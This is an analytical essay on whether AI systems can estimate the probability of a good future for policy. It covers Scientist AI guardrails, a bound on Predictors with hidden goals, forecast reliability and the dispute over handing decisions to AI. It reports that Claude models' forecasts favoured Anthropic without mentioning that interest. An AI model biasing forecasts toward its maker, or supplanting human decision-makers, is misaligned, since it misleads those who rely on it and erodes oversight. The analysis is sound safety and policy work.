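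The simple rule is only guaranteed to work after enough independent samples from an unchanging source, and the theorem does not say how many are enough. For other data, the 2024 paper uses a cutoff. A reading counts as plausible if its weight is at least a given fraction of the combined weight of itself and all the likelier readings. That fraction is 1 for the first reading, 0.3/0.9 = 0.33 for the second and 0.1 for the third. The bound is the highest chance of harm among the plausible readings:

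| Cutoff | Plausible readings | Bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 or less | All three | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | The first two | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | The first | 0.01 |

With the higher cutoffs, the "cautious" bound is lower than the average. To be at least 95 percent sure that the bound never understates the true risk, the cutoff must be below 0.05 times the prior probability of the correct reading. If that prior is 0.2, the cutoff must be below 0.01, so all three readings count and the bound is 0.4. This guarantee assumes that one of the readings is correct.

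More data may not help identify it. Bengio and colleagues compare the theory that a variable tracks harm with the theory that it tracks *recorded* harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit equally well, so their relative weights never change. The same is true of two readings of "harm" that agree on every case in the data. The third reading would keep its weight until someone supplied cases where people lost their freedom but not their lives or homes, and labeled them as harmful or not. The 2024 paper leaves the problem of producing data about harm to future work.

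The paper tests how caution affects reward with a simulated ten-armed slot machine that explodes if a payoff exceeds a certain amount. The most lucrative arms are therefore also the most dangerous. An AI player gets up to 25 pulls and learns about the payoffs as it goes. With a cutoff near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every arm, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With a cutoff near 1, it rejected few arms and explosions were frequent. Intermediate cutoffs did about as well as simply averaging. The limit on risk matters too, because a 10 percent chance of an explosion on each pull compounds to a 93 percent chance over 25 pulls.

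### Blocking harm and ranking good futures

Nothing in the mathematics prevents the designers from defining H as "the outcome is not good". The cautious estimate of a good outcome would then be the lowest probability on any plausible reading. For the policy used earlier to illustrate vagueness, the three sharpenings of "good" gave these probabilities:

| Option | Strict | Middle | Lax | Cautious estimate |
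| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No policy | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| The policy | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The cautious rule selects the policy, even though the policy doubles the chance of extinction from 10 to 20 percent. Every future that is good on the strict sharpening is also good on the other two, so the strict one always gives the lowest probability of a good outcome, and the rule uses only that one. The strict sharpening treats a benevolent dictatorship as no better than extinction. Using the broadest reading of "harm" at least errs towards blocking too much, but neither option is the safe default in a choice between two policies.

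A veto that uses this definition does no better. If it blocks any option with more than a 30 percent chance of an outcome that is not good on some plausible reading, it blocks both adopting the policy and not adopting it. When a veto blocks an AI agent's action, the agent can usually do nothing instead, but here the veto also blocks doing nothing.

Vetoes work better with a narrow event that nearly everyone wants to avoid. A rule against any option with more than a 15 percent chance of extinction would block the policy but allow the government to go without it, and people who disagree about dictatorship could still accept that rule. But the rule can't rank the options that pass. If two other policies each carried a 5 percent risk of extinction, and otherwise one led to a free society and the other to a benevolent dictatorship, the veto would treat them alike. If the dictatorship's risk were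 4 percent, choosing the option with the least harm would favour it, however much people valued freedom.

Averaging over the sharpenings produces a ranking, but the order depends on weights that are hard to justify. Scientist AI would be more useful to the minister if it gave the probability of each of the four futures and left people to judge how good each one is.

### Asking what people would endorse

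The minister could instead ask, "Would most people endorse this future after informed deliberation?" This is a modest version of defining the good by a procedure. The question is about people's reactions, so the system would not need a hidden variable for moral truth.

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls provide some relevant evidence. They bring together a random sample of people, give them information and let them question experts. They record participants' opinions afterwards, and some also record them beforehand. In Scientist AI's data, the final votes would be communication acts. Whether participants sincerely endorsed what they voted for would remain a hidden variable, because Bengio and colleagues treat beliefs as something nobody can observe directly. It is easier to settle whether more than half of 500 randomly chosen adults will vote yes at the end of a particular two-week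 assembly.

One assembly is weak evidence about what most people would decide. If 55 of 100 members vote yes, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the majority could easily be due to chance. Putting the same question to many assemblies, while varying the chair, the order of the arguments and the time allowed, would be more informative. If their conclusions agreed, a system could learn how deliberation tends to change people's minds. If the conclusions depended heavily on the order of the arguments, the minister would first have to specify the procedure.

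The larger difficulty is applying this evidence to the distant future. The July 2026 paper requires every future variable to share a causal mechanism, such as the same laws of physics, with something in the past. A vote on next year's transport plan plausibly shares a mechanism with past assemblies. It is much less clear that a few weeks of discussion about transport show what people would conclude about digital minds or permanent elite rule after years of reflection.

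For hidden matters like this, the claim is only that a system with enough computing power could tell whether the posterior probability lies within a given range. The most precise answer available might then be that the evidence supports a probability between 0.3 and 0.8.

### What exists so far

The July 2026 paper sets out requirements for Scientist AI, not a finished system. It contains no algorithm for sorting text into observations and communication acts, and its accuracy claims hold only as data and computing power grow without limit. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues noted that researchers had tried the proposed inference methods only on specialised theories with short descriptions. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November 2026, describes the system as still under construction.

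The paper's main theorem concerns the danger that training accidentally produces a Predictor with hidden goals:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, among those with similar training scores. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. The paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In its example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot must misjudge 100 crucial messages to each of 100 users, for a total of 10,000 errors. If one Predictor in a hundred made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

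The authors offer this number only as an illustration, and say that nobody can calculate C or R directly. The assumption that errors are independent is especially doubtful for value words, because a single wrong meaning of "harm" could cause all 10,000 errors at once. The authors accept that such a misreading would be dangerous, but expect it to be rare because it would conflict with paraphrases and implications elsewhere in the data. That reply depends on semantic anchoring, which is weakest for value words.

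LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or more capable agents built around the Predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends combining Scientist AI with other, partly independent controls.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested seven models that predict the effects of an AI agent's actions, and found them unreliable at predicting safety-critical risks, especially over longer horizons. None of them was a Scientist AI, which would be trained differently, but the result is another reason for caution because the minister's question has a far longer horizon than any agent's task.

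## Whether decision-makers should trust the estimate

Insurers can justify their probabilities with records of past floods and car crashes. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody can give a comparable justification for the probability that AI will wipe out humanity, and that governments should not base policy on it. The argument applies at least as strongly to the probability of a good outcome, because estimating that requires considering extinction from AI along with much else, and defining "good".

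### The case against using the number

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts the open release of AI models therefore owes an explanation to the companies that lose money. Citing a forecast of 10 percent is not enough unless the forecasters can explain how they reached it. Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic.

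One way to justify a probability estimate is to point to similar cases. Insurers do this with a driver's accident risk, where estimates might differ by 20 percent depending on the data used, which is accurate enough for their purposes. People have compared extinction from AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. But we can't learn from these comparisons whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main unknowns.

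Forecasters can also calculate the probability from a theory. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. No such theory exists for AI, where the unknowns concern technical progress and politics.

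Forecasters who rely on judgement they cannot explain can still point to a good record, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good record on other questions makes them reliable on this one. If an excellent election forecaster announced without evidence that aliens would land within a year, nobody would believe it. They also argue that a record cannot show whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. Suppose forecaster F always gives the true probability, and G does the same except that G never goes below 1 percent. If they answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that F had the better logarithmic score, and on the order of a trillion to be as sure with the Brier score.

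The point about rare dangers is weaker than it looks. The totals are so large because F and G answer different questions, so luck with the questions outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough with the logarithmic score. If every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1 percent, roughly 1,000 would be enough, because G would expect at least ten of those events and only about five would happen. A tournament could include that many questions. The point about aliens holds up better, because even a perfect score on a thousand rare accidents would not show skill at forecasting the end of humanity.

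Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect estimates that are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They also think an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of their range, because the logarithmic score adds an infinite penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens. But they acknowledge in a footnote that the score rewards reporting the mean. If someone thinks the true chance is between 0.01 and 1 percent, with each factor of ten equally likely, the mean is about 0.2 percent. That is above the median of 0.1 percent but far below 1 percent, and it is the right figure for calculating expected value.

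### Leaving the number out

A minister who refuses to use a number still has to judge how large the risk is. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, points out that words like "negligible" are forecasts too. She worked for Metaculus, so she had an interest in defending forecasts, but her reply identifies a real gap in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and they recommend policies that suit a range of estimates. Hickman asks how large the increase would be and what the range is.

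Numerical estimates can be checked for consistency, as one of Hickman's examples shows, though she did not intend it to. In the example, a person puts the risk from AI at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack shutting down the US power grid for a day at 1 percent. After such an attack happens, the person raises the risk estimate to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1 percent chance of an attack that would raise the risk to one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. Nobody could have spotted this if the person had said only that the risk was "negligible" and might become "small".

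Alexander makes a similar case in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. A space agency might act differently if a Mars landing by 2050 had a 5 percent chance than if it had a 25 percent chance, but the word "unlikely" could describe both. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that probabilities for unique events make sense, but they reject using these particular ones to justify public policy.

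Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a minister cannot defend a costly ban with a number that nobody can explain. But leaving AI unregulated also relies on a judgement that nobody can fully explain, that the risk is small enough to accept. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, which is a reasonable rule for bans but helps less when the government is deciding how to divide a research budget. They prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and a reader of their essay replied that the policies should also help if the risk is high. A policy that meets both conditions is a safe choice, but such a policy may not exist.

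### Separating evidence from ignorance

A single number may not be enough. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by a Georgetown University research centre, Lohn (2026) proposes reporting two, called Belief and Plausibility. He explains them with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and the other three are unknown.

- Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim. Only one face definitely has a star, so the Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6.
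- Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against the claim. Two faces definitely have no star, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6.
- Probability, if you assume that the unknown faces resemble the ones you have seen, is 1/3.

Lohn represents an expert's position as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it will not, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief in catastrophe is C, its plausibility is C + I, and its probability is C / (C + N).

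| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| A well-informed expert: [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| An expert who knows almost nothing: [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

Two experts could both put the probability of a catastrophe at 25 percent, even if the first has plenty of evidence, most of it against a catastrophe, and the second has hardly any. A decision-maker relying on the second expert might have good reason to pay for research before passing a law. With the first expert's estimate, more research would probably be a waste of time.

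The method can also show what a disagreement is about. In one study, a group worried about AI put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 0.25, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.001. Lohn points out that both could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, if the sceptics' triplet were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. The groups would then agree on the evidence for a catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. Nobody asked the groups for their triplets, so it is not known whether they agree in this way.

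Alexander sees no need for the extra numbers. He would give 50 percent for a fair coin, for a coin biased in an unknown direction, and for an unknown process with two outcomes labelled at random. He says a probability describes the balance between outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask. Lohn's main recommendation is that policymakers keep asking for a probability and also ask how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against it.

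Those questions seem clearly worthwhile, but the arithmetic is less convincing. The formula C / (C + N) assumes that what the expert doesn't know resembles what the expert knows. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes instead would put the probability of catastrophe at about 50 percent for the expert who knows almost nothing, and at 25 percent rather than 0.1 percent for the sceptics in the last example. Combining experts' judgments requires further choices. Suppose two independent experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe. If the rest is ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32 percent. If the rest is certainty of no catastrophe, it is 3 or 4.2 percent, depending on which of two standard rules one uses. Lohn acknowledges that having several methods with such varied results is an important shortcoming.

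Lohn also suggests that high Plausibility could motivate more aggressive policy. But for the expert who knows almost nothing, the Plausibility of avoiding a catastrophe is 0.999, which is higher than the Plausibility of having one. A minister who heard only one of these figures would be alarmed or reassured depending on which it was, so the system should always report both.

### Credences that are ranges

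Another response to thin evidence is to hold a range of credences instead of a single one. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, considers whether pausing AI development would lower existential risk. A pause could give safety research time to catch up, but it could also give an advantage to reckless developers who ignore it. Someone who has weighed both effects may be unable to say which is more likely, and may also not think they are equally likely.

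DiGiovanni represents this state of mind with a set of probability distributions. Under a rule called maximality, a person should prefer one action to another only if its expected value is higher on every distribution in the set. Suppose the probability that the minister's policy improves the long-run future ranges from 0.4 to 0.7. If an improvement is worth 100 and a failure is worth −100, relative to rejecting the policy, then the expected value of adopting it ranges from −20 to +40, and maximality permits either choice.

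A small extra benefit doesn't settle whether the policy is worthwhile. If the policy also brings a guaranteed gain of 5, the range becomes −15 to +45, which still includes negative and positive values. With a precise credence of 0.5, any extra gain would have been enough to favour the policy. DiGiovanni gives the example of an open letter in favour of a pause. A rise from 34,000 to 40,000 signatures would be some evidence that a pause would help, but too little to guide someone who has no clue about its overall effect.

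If we should think about the distant future this way, we may be clueless about which of our actions improve it. Research might not help much, because learning about one part of the problem leaves the rest as uncertain as before. DiGiovanni does not conclude that every choice is acceptable. The minister could decide on other grounds, such as keeping promises or respecting people's rights.

DiGiovanni argues that choosing an option does not require believing that its total effects are better. This is a fair answer to the common objection that every choice is a bet and so the minister's decision reveals a best guess, since a minister can keep a promise without any view about the year 3000. The endpoints are a bigger problem. If the range were 0.51 to 0.7 instead of 0.4 to 0.7, the expected value would be positive throughout and maximality would require the minister to choose the policy. DiGiovanni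 admits that the endpoints are somewhat arbitrary, but thinks a range is still less arbitrary than a single number. That may be true, but the minister's decision can still depend on an endpoint that is as hard to defend as the single number was.

An estimate may be a range because evidence is missing or because "good" is vague, and vagueness can leave a range even after all the evidence is in. A system that reports "between 40 and 70 percent" should therefore state whether more evidence would narrow the range or whether the decision-maker needs to say what "good" means.

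### The difference a policy makes

The minister may not need the overall probability of a good outcome, because the decision depends on how much the policy would change that probability. A comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay illustrates the difference. Suppose astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth and everyone was sure that a space agency would deflect it. The chance of extinction from the asteroid would be close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the mission for that reason.

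The overall risk still limits what a policy can achieve. Halving a 10 percent risk of catastrophe removes 5 percentage points, while halving a 0.1 percent risk removes only 0.05. So the minister can start by asking how large a reduction would justify the cost. Suppose a law is worth its cost if it lowers the risk by at least 0.1 points. If forecasters' estimates of the reduction range from 0.5 to 5 points, the law is justified whichever of them is right. If the estimates range from 0.01 to 5 points, whether it is justified depends on which forecaster is right.

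The commenter thought this approach hopeless for AI. With climate change, we have a fairly clear picture of what happens if nobody tries to reduce the danger. But AI companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that do what they are told, so a future with no safety effort is unrealistic. This is a good objection to asking about safety effort in general. It is weaker against comparing two specific draft laws, because that comparison doesn't require imagining a world without safety effort.

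Even then, the system has to estimate how likely adopting the policy would make a good outcome, not how likely a good outcome is given that the government adopts it. Confusing the two made a helpful policy look harmful in the earlier example of governments in a crisis, and it can also make a harmful policy look helpful. Suppose the minister knows whether the civil service is capable or weak, while outsiders consider both equally likely.

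| Civil service | Minister adopts the policy | Good outcome with the policy | Good outcome without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capable | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Weak | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

The policy lowers the chance of a good outcome by 5 percentage points whether or not the civil service is capable. But an outsider who hears that the minister has adopted it will conclude that the civil service is probably capable. The probability of a good outcome is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.71 given adoption and 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.44 given rejection. The minister's decision is evidence about the civil service's capability but did not cause it, and Greaves's *Secret lock-in* has the same structure.

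### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed futarchy, a form of government that would use such conditional estimates to make decisions. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and betting markets would estimate how each proposed policy would affect it. His slogan is "vote on values, but bet on beliefs." This division is attractive because forecasters only have to predict what will happen, while the public decides what matters.

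In a simple version, one market sells a ticket that pays a dollar if the outcome is good, but refunds buyers if the government rejects the policy. A second market sells the same ticket, but refunds buyers if the government adopts the policy. In the example above, the first ticket would be worth 71 cents and the second 44 cents, so a government that followed the prices would adopt a harmful policy.

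This happens because the minister decides using information that traders don't have. If the government committed to following the prices, adoption would no longer reveal anything about the civil service. The tickets would then be worth 55 and 60 cents, and the prices would correctly favor rejection. Adoption could still reveal something if the people making the final trades knew more than everyone else. Publishing the minister's information before trading starts would help. A more thorough remedy is to decide, say, one case in twenty by lottery and refund every bet in the other nineteen. The prices would then measure what the policy causes, because the result of a lottery has nothing to do with the civil service. But traders would have much less reason to do careful research, and the government would sometimes have to adopt a policy that everyone considered bad.

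Decision markets also depend on the vote about values. Legislators would need to agree on a measure that someone can calculate, such as the population, life expectancy and democracy figures in the earlier question about 2100, and anything the measure left out would not affect prices. Bets about the long-run future would also take decades to settle, so Hanson's proposal seems better suited to policies whose main effects appear within a few years.

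### Forecasts that change what they predict

Publishing a forecast can make it wrong. Suppose a good outcome has an 80 percent chance if parliament passes an emergency law and a 40 percent chance if it doesn't, and parliament will pass the law only if the published forecast is below 50 percent. If the system publishes 40 percent, parliament passes the law and the true chance becomes 80 percent. Publishing 80 percent also fails, because parliament then doesn't pass the law and the true chance is 40 percent. Any other figure would be wrong too, since the true chance can only be 40 or 80 percent.

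In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a correct public forecast exists if people's reactions change gradually with it. For example, if optimism makes people careless, so that publishing a forecast of p percent makes the true chance 90 − p/2 percent, then a forecast of 60 percent is correct. But there can be more than one correct forecast. Confidence can attract investment and encourage rivals to cooperate, so publishing 20 percent might make the true chance 20 percent, while publishing 80 percent might make it 80 percent. Accuracy alone gives no reason to choose between them. Most people would want the system to publish 80 percent, but a system that chooses forecasts for their effects is steering events, which Bengio's team wants to prevent by rewarding answers only for accuracy.

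A simple improvement is to publish the probability under each decision. A forecast of "80 percent with the law and 40 percent without it" stays correct however parliament votes, as long as the forecast affects the outcome only through that vote, and it gives parliament the comparison it needs.

### What would make an AI adviser trustworthy

The company that makes an AI adviser may also have a stake in its answer. Betley and colleagues found that Claude models' forecasts favoured Anthropic. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so an official forecast about AI could now affect its share price within minutes. A government considering a limit on AI development should not rely only on systems made by companies the limit would affect. It can also test for bias by swapping the names of companies and parties in the question and checking whether the answer changes.

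*Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Lukas Finnveden and colleagues, suggests that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning false statements that a system could reasonably have avoided, and that independent institutions should evaluate systems both before and after release. Evaluators could apply this standard to statements they can check, such as a report of last year's unemployment figures. But no future event would show that a 70 percent estimate of the probability of a good outcome for humanity was negligent, so evaluators would have to examine how the system arrived at it.

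They could start by requiring the system to report the definition of a good outcome it used, along with results under several other definitions that citizens hold. If the policy does better than the alternatives under all of them, the minister can rely on that result without deciding whose values are right. The system should also explain its reasoning well enough for the minister to defend it in public, as Narayanan and Kapoor demand. An explanation isn't enough, though, because the output of Betley's models rarely referred to the interest that had shifted their answers.

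A good record on related questions would help too. Even Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, because skill at these can be measured. But they warn that a forecast's usefulness depends on how the question defines its terms. When they wrote, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96 percent chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams. For the minister, useful related questions would be whether similar laws took effect, how companies responded, and how often the system's estimates of a policy's effects matched the results of later trials.

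Asking several systems is worthwhile only if their errors are fairly independent. Suppose each of five systems has a typical error of 10 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the average has a typical error of 10/√5, or about 4.5 points. If the correlation between any two systems' errors is 0.8, the average's typical error is about 9.2 points, so the other four systems add little. Language models learn from much of the same text, including the same surveys about AI risk, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. A system built differently, such as Scientist AI, would add more, as would a team of human forecasters who had not seen the models' answers.

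### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

If AI advisers earn this kind of trust, people may ask why a minister should make the final decision at all. AI companies argued about this publicly in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters argue that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which people should use if statistics show they are safer.

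The report linked this view to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that society would want to turn over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. It also noted his statement that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

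Executives at rival companies opposed handing human control over to AI, though they did not name Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a handover. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called gradually handing over society's future a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He opposes AI governing society but often favours AI completing a task such as designing a cancer drug. The same Axios reporter wrote in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026) that Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans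 about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei. Axios stood by its report.

Observers disagree about how to read Amodei's reply. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks on the topic, while Castro wrote that Amodei pointed to essays and interviews in which he had supported democratic oversight. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent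 with Amodei's other public statements. None of these companies' leaders is a neutral witness, because the companies all sell AI and face a public that is increasingly hostile to it.

Many people who expect a handover to AI do not want one. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball calls this expectation a "silent consensus" and urges people to reject it. He says it rests on a feeling that the handover is inevitable, not on agreement that it would be good. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Teslo describes an employee of a large AI company who said rule by AI was not his preferred outcome but was much better than everyone dying. Mowshowitz argues that opponents of a handover have no better plan that would be stable, apart from not building superintelligent AI. That is a serious challenge to executives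 who promise both superintelligence and human control, but it gives no reason to think a handover would turn out well.

The comparison with self-driving cars is persuasive for tasks that resemble driving. People agree on what a crash is, and cars make millions of trips, so their safety record is good evidence of how safe they are. People don't agree on what counts as failure in governing a civilisation, and there aren't millions of attempts to learn from. Amodei's distinction therefore seems sound in principle, but people could gradually stop observing it in practice. A minister who adopts whichever policy gets the highest estimate has handed over the decision, whatever the law says about who makes it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that people will lose control simply because they no longer understand finance, politics or science.

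An AI system's estimate could not settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about what a good outcome is. Suppose a handover would have a 90 percent chance of leading to the comfortable but powerless future and a 10 percent chance of leading to extinction. Without a handover, the free future would have a 60 percent chance, and the benevolent dictatorship and extinction would each have a 20 percent chance. The handover would then raise the probability of a good outcome from 80 to 90 percent under the lax definition, which excludes only extinction, but lower it from 60 percent to zero under the strict definition, which requires people to be free.
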